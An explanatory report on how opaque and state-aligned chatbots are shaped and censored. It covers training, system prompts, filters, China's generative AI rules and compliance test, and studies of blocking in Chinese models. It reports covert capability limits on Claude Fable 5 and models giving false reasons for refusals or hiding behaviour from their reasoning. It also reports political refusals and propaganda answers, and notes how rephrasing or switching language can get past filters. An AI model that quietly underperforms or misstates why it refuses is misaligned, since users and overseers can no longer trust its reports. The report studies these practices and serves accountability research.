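# Opaque and state-aligned chatbots: can users trust AI systems they cannot inspect?

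## What can users of a chatbot see, and who controls the rest?

A chatbot is a program that replies in ordinary language to whatever its user types. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, is the best known. Others include Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google), Grok (Elon Musk's company xAI) and the Chinese services DeepSeek and Qwen. All of them run on large language models, systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. People use chatbots to look up facts, including about wars, elections and governments. Most users see little more than their question and the answer.

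A chatbot is opaque when its users cannot inspect its behaviour and training, because the developer keeps them secret, because the model is hard to interpret, or both. Some opaque chatbots are also state-aligned, meaning that their political answers follow a government's line, in some countries because the law requires it. Bailey and Schneider (2023), in *AI Shouldn’t Decide What’s True*, noted that a search engine returns a list of sites for the reader to weigh, while a chatbot returns a few paragraphs without explaining their source. They also warned that an authoritarian regime or an irresponsible company could build a chatbot that follows an ideological line.

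### The path of one question

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes the trained model from the product that a company builds around it. Both affect how a chatbot answers a question such as what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989.

The developer first chose text for pre-training, when the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Outsiders learn little about the collection. In the system card (a long safety report) for its 2026 models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models. Readers can't tell from this how many of the documents about 1989 came from Chinese state newspapers and how many from foreign reporters.

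In the next stage, post-training, the developer trains the model on sample answers and rewards the kind of answer that human raters prefer. This teaches the model how to answer, what to refuse and what tone to take. A developer could train it to respond to a question about 1989 with a full account or an official formula, or to refuse, with or without giving a reason. Lin argues that post-training alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and that the pre-training text already had its own norms and omissions, so there is no neutral model underneath to recover.

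The operator (the company running the product, which may not be the developer) puts a system prompt before the user's question. This is a set of standing instructions that the user usually does not see. Anthropic's *System prompts* page gives one version for the Claude apps, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic does not publish the versions for other chats. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the published text also omits the descriptions of the tools available to the model. System prompts can include political facts. Willison recounts that an earlier Claude prompt had a passage about Donald Trump's presidency because the model's older training data led it to deny that Trump was president.

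If web search is on, software finds pages and adds passages from them to the model's input. The user may get links to those pages but doesn't see which pages the software passed over. The model generates its answer piece by piece, usually choosing each piece with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers.

Software outside the model, called an external filter, can block the question, a search result or the answer. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that ChatGPT users see an answer only if the model generates one and a separate moderation system does not flag it. DeepSeek's official app also has filters, and Lin describes them interrupting or overwriting answers about Tiananmen.

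Users may see some of the model's written reasoning, the intermediate steps that many recent models produce before they answer. The operator also decides how much of this reasoning to show. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, developers complained about getting summaries of Gemini's reasoning instead of the raw text.

| Layer | Who controls it | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
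| Pre-training data | The developer | At most a general description |
| Post-training | The developer, with paid raters | The resulting behaviour, and sometimes a statement of principles |
| System prompt | The operator | Usually nothing; a few companies publish some versions |
| Web search | The operator and its search provider | Often links to the pages used |
| External filter | The operator or a hosting company | An error, a notice, a vanished answer or nothing |
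| Displayed answer | The operator | The answer, and sometimes reasoning or a summary of it |

### Secrecy and technical inscrutability

Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues observe in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that chatbots lack data transparency and algorithmic transparency for most users, meaning that these users know neither what text a model learned from nor how it turns a question into an answer. Part of this ignorance comes from secrecy, which a company can end by disclosing what it knows.

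Anthropic did so in June 2026, under pressure. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card said Fable 5 would deliberately weaken its answers to requests for help with cutting-edge AI development, without telling the user. The original wording, which Willison (2026) quoted before Anthropic removed it, listed the methods: modifying the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and fine-tuning a small set of its weights. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested within hours, and the next day the company apologised and promised to make the limits visible.

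Its explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduced, was that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, with fewer false alarms, and can ship sooner. The restricted topic was AI research, not politics, but the methods are not specific to AI research, and a user who asked about an election would be no better able to notice them.

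Even with full disclosure, a chatbot's model would remain technically inscrutable. It consists of billions of numbers, and Bailey and Schneider write that nobody can infer a rationale from them. It has no entry for "June 1989" that an auditor could look up. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies Chinese models that refuse political questions, give false answers or omit key facts. Anyone can download the weights of one of these models, Qwen3-32B, but the researchers still had to assemble questions with known answers, generate ten responses to each and compare techniques for drawing out what the model had learned. Access to weights helps an auditor but does not remove the need for this kind of testing.

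### What an open-weight model leaves closed

Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. The person running it can write a new system prompt, leave out the company's filters or train the model further. Independent groups have done this with DeepSeek-R1, and Lin reports that their versions refuse fewer political questions while largely keeping the original's abilities. This suggests that R1's censorship is partly in its weights and that people can partly remove it.

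The download does not include the training documents, the sample answers or the instructions to raters. *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT* (2025) cites an old American example, OpenAI's GPT-2. OpenAI released all 1.5 billion weights under a permissive licence, but never fully documented how it sourced and filtered the eight million web pages used to train the model. Outsiders can therefore test what an open-weight model does, but often cannot trace why it does it.

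The same model can also behave differently depending on how a person reaches it. An app adds the operator's system prompt, search and filters. A programming interface (API), which lets other software send questions to the model, may drop some of these layers or add different ones. Weights running on a private computer come with none of them. Anthropic sells one set of weights as two products: Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Fable 5, with more safeguards, for everyone else. When a request triggers a Fable 5 filter in the app, an older Claude model answers instead. The main API blocks the request by default.

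Chinese models show the same gap on political topics. *R1dacted* (2025) found little censorship in a downloaded copy of QwQ-32B but much stricter censorship in its official web chat. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), sensitive prompts sent to Qwen3 Max through an API returned error codes, which suggests a filter blocked them before they reached the model.

A test result therefore applies to the way the testers accessed the model. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. The Board switched off those services' optional filters and used its own system prompt. This is a sensible way to study the underlying models, but the Board says explicitly that it does not reproduce what people see in an app.

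### Three sources of political slant

A slanted or missing answer can have three different origins. One is political censorship, in which a company restricts political content because a government requires it. DeepSeek-R1 is an example, since Lin says its post-training took place under state-mandated constraints.

Owner steering is when a company or its owner changes a chatbot's political answers without a legal order. In February 2025, Grok blocked results saying that Musk and Trump "spread misinformation", and Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that xAI's chief engineer blamed one employee. The change favoured Musk, the company's owner, and no law was involved.

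Inherited bias is a slant that a model picks up from its training text without anyone instructing it to. A government can also cause this bias by scripting or selecting much of the text on a subject, even if it gives no orders to anyone at the AI company.

Different causes of a chatbot's behavior can look identical from the outside. The Oversight Board found that the ten models it tested were more than twice as likely to refuse to write criticism of governments that punish it, but could not say whether the cause was training data, post-training, deliberate restrictions or some mixture. Sometimes the pattern of failure gives a clue. When Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions in May 2025, computer scientists interviewed by 404 Media suspected the system prompt. One of them, Guzdial, reasoned that a subtler change to the weights would have affected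 only relevant questions and taken far longer to make. But the change to Grok was clumsy, and a more careful one would leave fewer clues.

The word "authoritarian" needs similar care because people apply it to chatbots in two senses. It can mean that an authoritarian state's rules govern the chatbot, or that a single authority, such as a company or its owner, can change the chatbot's answers without notice, wherever the company is based. Evidence of state control consists of laws, orders and filings, together with tests of whether the answers follow the official line. Evidence of unchecked private control concerns who can alter each layer, whether anyone must approve or announce a change, and how answers shift over time. Fable 5's hidden limits are evidence of private control, not state control. A Chinese chatbot may well be authoritarian in both senses, but a biased answer about Taiwan does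 not establish either by itself.

### Asking the chatbot why

A user can ask a chatbot why it refused, but the reply is more generated text. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model produces an explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to information about what that process did. The explanation tends to be highly plausible, whether or not it is accurate.

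In tests for *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), models gave an ethical reason in 70% of refusals, gave no reason in 23% and cited a policy in only 6%. When a company rule causes a refusal, the user may well be given a moral objection instead.

The Oversight Board found cases where a model's stated reason for refusing a request was almost certainly wrong, because the policy it cited did not exist as far as the Board could tell. Some models refused to write protest flyers against leaders such as Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, and then wrote the same kind of flyer against Donald Trump or King Charles.

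After X, Musk's social network, briefly suspended Grok's account in August 2025, the chatbot gave users several explanations. It said the cause was its statements about genocide in Gaza, according to RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025). It also blamed technical bugs and the platform's policy on hateful conduct. Dawn's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* quotes a reply in which Grok blamed a July update that had loosened its filters. Musk said that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". He had an interest in playing the episode down, but Grok's shifting answers support his remark.

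There is a case for the other side. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models questions about health, business and ethics, then asked other models to predict the answers to slightly altered questions, with and without the explanation. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

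(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises correct predictions from 70% to 79%, for instance, it gains 9 of a possible 30 points and scores 30%. Actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations did help. But 5–15% of them were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor got the altered case wrong. In one driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight and kill four men, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

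The Board's flyers fail the same test, because anyone who believed in a policy against criticising named leaders would have wrongly predicted a refusal for Trump as well. Mayne and colleagues did not study political refusals, where a developer may have trained the model to give a particular excuse, so their averages probably make explanations of that kind look more reliable than they are. Similarly, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) directly studied models' access to their own internal states and found a real but limited ability, with models still usually failing.

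A model's written reasoning is a better source than an explanation it gives afterwards, but it is also incomplete. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found sensitive terms in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning that were missing from its final answers, so users who can read the reasoning sometimes learn more. But *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) identified factors that influenced models without appearing in their reasoning, including gender and race in hiring decisions. Training can make the reasoning less complete. If a developer penalises a model for mentioning a behaviour in its reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning the behaviour while continuing to do it.

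A notice from the software that did the blocking is more reliable evidence. When a Fable 5 filter stops a request through the API, the response includes a category for the refusal, and in the app, the user sees which model answered instead. These messages record something the filter did, but not who decided that it should cover the topic or at whose request.

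## What does Chinese law require of chatbots?

Published rules restrict what chatbots offered to the public in mainland China may say. The main text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (the national internet regulator), issued in July 2023. The Measures took effect that August, and a technical standard turns their broad terms into a test with pass marks.

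### Content rules, filing and penalties

Article 4 requires those who provide or use generative AI services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", a set of twelve principles that the Communist Party promotes. It prohibits inciting separatism, subversion of the state or the overthrow of the socialist system, as well as content that endangers national security or harms the nation's image. The ban also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". The rest of the article deals with discrimination, intellectual property, personal rights and accuracy.

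The article names no events or people, so a company must decide for itself whether an account of the Tiananmen killings harms the nation's image. It bears the risk of guessing wrong because Article 9 makes it responsible as the producer of the content. If it discovers illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop generating it, correct the model through measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. It must also act against people who use the service for illegal activities, keep records, and report to the authorities.

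Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The Measures do not define the phrase, but it very likely covers general-purpose chatbots. Under Article 19, inspectors can make a company explain where its training data came from, what rules its data labellers followed and how its algorithms work. The regulator can therefore examine parts of the system that users cannot, but inspectors must keep what they learn confidential.

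Article 21 refers regulators to the penalties in other laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. It sets no fines of its own. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators may issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order corrections. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they order it to suspend the service. A violation that is also a crime can be prosecuted.

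### Services offered abroad

The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, including services sold through an API. They exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. They would therefore not cover a model that a Chinese company offered only abroad, though other Chinese laws could still bind the company. The Measures do not mention releasing model weights for download.

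This exemption may make little difference to foreign users, because a company can use the same model in China and abroad. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots with accounts set to New York and the language set to simplified Chinese. All three kept strictly to Beijing's official narratives.

Article 20 covers foreign services that reach mainland users. If they break the rules, the Cyberspace Administration can have other agencies take "technical measures", which could include blocking them. Foreign companies can also file. The business outlet Yicai (2026) reported in November that Apple had completed a filing to extend Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, to tablets and laptops.

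### The compliance test

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard (GB/T 45654-2025) from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, contains the test now in force. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. Its drafters included a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, as well as DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud, which have to meet the standard themselves.

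The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China class the standard as "recommended", so it is formally voluntary. But according to its introduction, the standard supports filing, registration and testing. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by CEIAS, a Slovak think tank that studies Asia, describes the test as a condition of approval for public launch.

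An appendix to the standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of core socialist values and closely follow Article 4. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are injuries to other people's rights, such as defamation. The remaining two are grossly inaccurate answers and useless answers, which concern services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information.

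Political criteria apply to pre-training as well as to post-training and filters. Before training, a developer must sample each data source, such as a website, and reject the entire source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". That label covers 29 of the 31 risks, including harm to the national image. If reviewers decided that 6% of the articles on a foreign news site harmed China's image, the developer could not use any of the site. The developer must filter all the data it keeps, and then check at least 4,000 items by hand, of which at least 96% must be clean. The standard also requires developers to combine foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data, but gives no ratio.

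The standard also requires the company to keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week. The list must include at least 200 keywords for each socialist-values risk and 100 for each form of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, and the company has wide discretion over the rest. Companies can use the keywords to filter training data and to detect prohibited input from users, who may lose access if they keep entering it. For a model that runs on a phone, the standard requires a module on the device that keeps logs and checks answers with tools such as a keyword list.

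The company must also keep three banks of questions and update them at least monthly. The content bank contains questions that could draw out any of the 31 risks. The must-refuse bank covers the socialist-values and discrimination risks. The must-answer bank covers China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", along with gender, age, occupation and health.

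| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Must-refuse | 500 | 300 | Model refuses at least 95% |
| Must-answer | 500 | 300 | Model refuses at most 5% |

A model can pass even if one in ten of its answers to the content bank includes prohibited material. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's output before any other processing, so an external filter should not improve this score. The Measures still hold the company responsible for what reaches the public, which gives it a reason to add filters on top of training.

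Suppose a company tests a new general-purpose chatbot. Reviewers find prohibited material in 70 of 1,000 answers to the content bank, so 93% qualify, and the software check gives a similar result. The chatbot refuses 291 of 300 must-refuse questions, or 97%. But it refuses 24 of 300 must-answer questions, or 8%, including a simple one about how the National People's Congress works. The chatbot fails because it refuses too many must-answer questions, and a model must meet every pass mark.

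The company then retrains the chatbot to be less cautious. It now refuses only nine must-answer questions, within the limit of 15. But it now refuses fewer must-refuse questions too, and fails again because its total of 282, or 94%, is below the required 285.

### What the limit on refusals encourages

Refusing is the easiest way to avoid a prohibited answer. But the 5% limit restricts refusals on subjects including China's political system and history, and the answers must still avoid all 31 risks. The easiest way to meet both demands is probably to train the model to give the official account. The chatbot then answers the question about the National People's Congress by describing the body as the government would. Users may find this harder to notice than a refusal.

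The limit may also be weaker than it looks. CEIAS points out that the harmless questions are not public and that the companies most likely write them. Yu's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, an analysis from early 2024, provides some evidence that companies write their own tests, noting that DeepSeek had a group of twenty people constructing test cases for its safety categories. The must-answer bank needs only 20 questions on each subject, and a company could choose easy ones. Its chatbot could then pass while refusing many legitimate questions close to a sensitive topic. A 5% limit is therefore compatible with the refusal rates of 30–60% that Pan and Xu measured for Chinese models on sensitive political questions.

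Specialised models are allowed to refuse more questions. If a model serves only one field, its developer may move unrelated subjects from the must-answer bank to the must-refuse bank. A programming assistant could therefore pass while refusing to discuss Chinese history at all.

### Registration and enforcement

The number of registered services has grown quickly. Yu counted 40 approved models and applications in early 2024. CEIAS gives 611 services as of November 2025, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 by the end of that year. The Cyberspace Administration of China gave the latest official count in a notice of 20 November 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). By 31 October, 1,245 services had completed the national filing, and local offices had registered another 955 applications that call an already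 filed model through an API or similar means.

Filing appears to involve a real review, since it takes longer than a simple notification should. According to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), Beijing officials said that one-on-one guidance for applicants had reduced the average time to two months.

After a chatbot launches, the Cyberspace Administration relies on inspections and periodic campaigns. Cao (2025) reported in *China announces nationwide campaign against AI misuse* that the campaign begun in April 2025 had two phases. The first targeted illegal applications and missing labels on AI-generated content, and the second targeted rumours and impersonation. By 20 June, regulators had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 items, according to Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since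 April* (2025).

TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that Shanghai's regulator told the social platforms Xiaohongshu and Bilibili and the shopping company PDD to remove unauthorised AI products and content. The targets included voice cloning, tools that undress people in photographs, and unregistered AI services. Xiaohongshu and Bilibili also opened channels for reporting harmful AI content.

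In a four-month campaign that started in April 2026, regulators looked more closely at the models themselves. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) listed registration and safety review among the things they would examine. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that the first phase led to action against more than 14,000 AI products and the removal of over six million items and nine open-source datasets. In Zhejiang province, regulators checked models' review systems and the safety of training text. They also had companies improve how their systems judge meaning and retest those systems frequently.

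The same Xinhua report credits several companies with specific changes:

- Huawei added a check of AI filings and labels to its app store.
- Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and its matching of content against digital fingerprints.
- Zhipu built a review model for conversations in which the user's intention changes over several turns.
- MiniMax blocked attempts to write viruses and phishing software.
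- DeepSeek added software to its data collection and preparation that looks for samples planted to manipulate a model.

The OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives totals of 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps for what appears to be the second phase.

These totals are poor evidence about political censorship. They come from the government, which does not separate political material from fraud, fake videos or missing labels, and most of the violations it names are not political. Alibaba's keyword blocking could target political material or other violations. The campaigns do show that regulators intervene in training data and review systems, where a political requirement would also take effect.

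China widened its rules in April 2026, when the Cyberspace Administration and four other departments issued measures on services that imitate human companionship or personality. The measures require security management throughout a service's life and bar providers from giving users' interaction data to third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) records that they took effect in July, when the regulator also announced filings for seven AI services that run on phones. China's planning agency said it would speed up work on a general AI law.

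### The official case and the critics

The Measures' stated aims are to promote the healthy development of generative AI, preserve national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of citizens and organisations. Article 3 calls for equal emphasis on development and security, with "tolerant and cautious" regulation. The Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, lists manipulation of public opinion and the mass spread of misleading information among the risks the Measures address. These risks could affect many people, since China has 602 million users of generative AI, according to China Daily (2026). Much of the standard also provides ordinary protections for users. For example, companies must give users an easy way to stop their conversations from being used for training.

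CEIAS argues that the rules go beyond banning certain answers, because a company has to prove that its model recognises sensitive political topics and stays within approved limits. The text of the rules supports this criticism. Neither Article 4 nor the standard makes an exception for accurate statements that harm the nation's image. Article 7 requires companies to improve the truth and objectivity of their training data, but the Measures do not specify what should happen when a true account is prohibited. The standard measures accuracy by agreement with "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", which is reasonable for a question about chemistry but favours the official version when the question is about a protest that state media do not report.

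CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and rapid model releases in China's AI industry.

### What the public registry leaves out

The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes a list of the services that have completed the filing. It also tells applications to display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number, in a prominent place or on the product's details page. Users can therefore check that a chatbot has gone through the process and, if a small company runs it, find out whose model it uses.

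The registry does not include a model's scores, test questions or keyword list, or the kind of training data summary that the EU's AI Act requires from developers of general-purpose models. Neither the Measures nor the standard requires a chatbot to tell users which rule caused a refusal, or that an answer follows an official line. The notices cover only completed filings, so outsiders cannot tell how many applicants failed the test or what they changed to pass.

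## Where in a chatbot are political answers blocked, and does this affect other answers?

A Chinese company can keep a chatbot within the law by training the model to avoid certain answers, by placing filters around it, or both. Only the effects of the training carry over to a downloaded copy. A filter for a politician's name can also block ordinary work, such as a question about a company's accounts, and political training might change how a model writes software.

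### Filters at the input, search and output stages

*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) is a study of the filters in five web chatbots: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao (from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok), Kimi (from the start-up Moonshot AI) and Qwen. The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 questions that seemed likely to trigger censorship. They put each question in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, for a total of 240. In March 2025, they used a program to enter every question into every chatbot five times, each time in a new chat with web search on.

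The program saved what appeared on the screen. The researchers also decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the companies' servers, so they could see text that a server sent but the page did not display. Comparing the two records showed at which stage a service had stopped an answer.

An input filter checks the question before the chatbot starts to search or answer. Every question the services blocked this way contained a word or combination of words that triggered the filter on its own. The filters therefore appear to match keywords, and Chinese companies already have to keep keyword lists for their compliance test.

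At the search stage, Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped after choosing its search terms but before sending any results. DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu-Chat also stopped after the results had reached the browser but before the first word of an answer. Kimi did this 121 times.

An output filter checks the answer while the model is producing it. When the researchers asked Qwen "Who is the leader of China?", the server sent a complete and correct answer naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw a message about a problem connecting to the model, with a warning that the output might contain inappropriate content. The answer didn't criticize anyone, so the filter probably reacted to Xi's name.

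| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total (of 240) | Most common stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 | Output |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 | Output |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 | Input |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 | Output |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 | Input |

These totals count every question that a service blocked at least once in five runs, so they overstate the chance of a block on any one attempt. Baidu-Chat blocked 78% of the questions at least once, but only 42% of attempts (504 of 1,200).

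DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen were very consistent at the input stage. Qwen's input filter, for example, stopped the same 33 questions in all five runs. Output filters were much less predictable. They blocked 349 questions at least once but only 29 in every run, counting each question separately for each service. An input filter checks the same text each time, whereas the model writes a new answer in each run and may or may not use a forbidden term. Some questions are hard to answer without such a term. Saying who leads China usually requires naming Xi, and DeepSeek's output filter blocked that question in at least four of the five runs in each language.

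Asking again may therefore work if the chatbot's output was blocked, but probably won't if the input filter stopped the question. Changing the language may help. Qwen's input filter stopped two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty in English, but Qwen usually answered both in full in Chinese.

Some services answered less often when they searched the web. Excluding input blocks, DeepSeek answered 88% of the time when it skipped the search and 22% when it completed one. The search results may have put sensitive material into its answers, since DeepSeek blocked 28 of the 33 replies for which it had retrieved a Wikipedia page. But services may also be more likely to search when a question is sensitive. Baidu-Chat had the opposite pattern and answered 65% of the time after a completed search.

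### What the filter counts leave out

Ablove and colleagues counted only blocking by software outside the model, so an evasive or slanted answer counted as a success. Doubao's low total therefore does not show that it was the most open of the five. The researchers did notice some such answers. In one of five runs, Qwen described the dismissal of the foreign minister Qin Gang as a normal rotation of officials, and in the other four it mentioned reports of an extramarital affair. They use this case to argue that companies add filters because a model that gives the official version one time in five cannot satisfy a strict legal duty.

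The experts chose the questions to provoke censorship, so the totals don't measure how often an ordinary user meets a block. The totals also reflect the services only at the time of testing, and these services change often. The researchers ran the main tests from their university in the United States. Smaller tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025 found the same filters, so users abroad were subject to them too. The study does not establish whether users in mainland China face stricter filters.

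It can be hard to tell from the screen which layer blocked an answer. DeepSeek's input filter gave no warning, and Doubao's filter displayed its refusal like any other reply. DeepSeek's model itself also refused 36 times in the tests, always beginning with "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question". Only the network traffic showed which refusals came from the filter.

Other failures look purely technical. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an AI agent was summarising research on DeepSeek's censorship when its reply broke off mid-sentence. A line of Chinese followed, saying it could not answer for now and suggesting another topic. The notice "An unknown error occurred" then appeared. A user who could not read Chinese would have had little reason to suspect a political filter.

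### Restrictions in the weights

An early paper, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), reported that R1's censorship seemed absent when people ran the model on their own machines, but later tests of the full model contradict this.

The largest study is *R1dacted*, by Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues. They first had to separate political censorship from ordinary safety refusals. An existing collection of 1,156 prompts about China did not do this well, because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them, and many were requests for harmful material. The researchers therefore identified 96 sensitive topics from 1,965 articles that censors had removed from the Chinese internet. They gathered questions on these topics from Reddit and Twitter and generated others with GPT-4o. They discarded any question that any of three American models flagged as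 unsafe and kept only those that R1 censored, which left 10,030 English prompts.

The researchers selected those prompts for being censored, so that number doesn't measure how often R1 censors. To measure that, they wrote 30 new questions on each of the 96 topics. R1 censored every question on 66 topics and more than 90% of the questions on 86. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's economic campaign that ended in famine. Chinese censors had already acted on these topics, so the results show how thoroughly the training covered censored subjects and may not apply to questions about China in general.

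R1 refused outright in only 2.7% of the censored answers in the main collection. In the other 97.3%, it gave a stock answer favourable to China. For example, when asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come. A test that counts only refusals would miss nearly all of the censored answers.

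The censorship also depended on the task and the language of the request. The researchers found none when they asked R1 to summarise or translate the deleted articles. R1 censored 99.6% of the prompts when they were translated into Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi, perhaps because DeepSeek's political training contained less Korean and Farsi material.

DeepSeek probably added much of this censorship when it turned an earlier model, V3, into R1. V3 censored about 13% of the same 10,030 prompts. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the researchers had picked prompts that R1 censored, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large. The downloaded copy of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which was much freer than its web chat, clearly refused only 13 of the prompts. DeepSeek had thus put political restrictions into R1's weights, whereas Alibaba relied mostly on software outside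 the model for QwQ.

Findings about QwQ don't necessarily apply to other Alibaba models. For *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), people reviewed Chinese-language answers from four models to 32 politically sensitive questions. They classed 94% of Qwen's answers and 78% of DeepSeek-R1's as Communist Party propaganda. All the models in the study could detect the political content, but some answered factually while others refused or gave the official line. This suggests that training had taught them how to respond to sensitive topics as well as how to detect them. Consistent with this, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared the internal activity of different models and found a pattern linked to Chinese government positions in both Qwen3 and a DeepSeek-R1 model.

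*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed clearly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but those from a copy of R1 on Amazon's cloud service did not. The two versions were nearly indistinguishable on American political questions. Their difference on the sensitive subjects is hard to explain if the weights contain the restriction, because the Amazon copy should then have had it too.

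The way a host formats its requests may explain the difference. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped this step in the cases that Naseh and colleagues classed as censored. When they made it begin by reasoning, it gave full answers to 97.9% of the prompts. A host whose standard formatting also makes R1 reason first could remove much of the censorship without changing the model's weights. The audit did not test this explanation.

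### Reasoning that does not match the answer

Missing reasoning in R1's answers is a possible warning sign for users. Lin adds that when a prompt combines an ordinary task with a sensitive question, R1 can drop its step-by-step reasoning once it reaches the sensitive part.

In other cases, R1 writes out its reasoning, but its answer contradicts it. The American security company CrowdStrike asked R1 to write software for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. In CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), R1 refused 45% of these requests, while Western models almost always complied. Before giving a one-line refusal, R1 would note that the group was sensitive, decide to focus on the technical side, and write a detailed plan, often with pieces of code.

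CrowdStrike ran the full model without DeepSeek's app or API, so no DeepSeek filter could have caused the refusals. CrowdStrike calls the behaviour an "intrinsic kill switch". The tests show only that training had made a refusal likely at that point, not that the model has a separate mechanism for refusing, as the name suggests. R1 still wrote the code in more than half of the cases.

QwQ's rare refusals followed a similar pattern. When asked to summarise what happened in Tiananmen Square, it covered in its reasoning the protests, the declaration of martial law and the killings. It then wrote that it could not discuss the subject and declined the request.

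### Models trained on R1's answers

DeepSeek also released six smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, in this case about 800,000 samples from R1. People often call these smaller models "R1" too, and they are much easier to run on a private computer than the original, which has 671 billion weights. This may be why early users thought local copies were uncensored.

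*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites *R1dacted* as evidence that R1's censorship transfers to distilled models. However, the six distilled models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the 10,030 prompts, and most of the censored prompts concerned Tiananmen.

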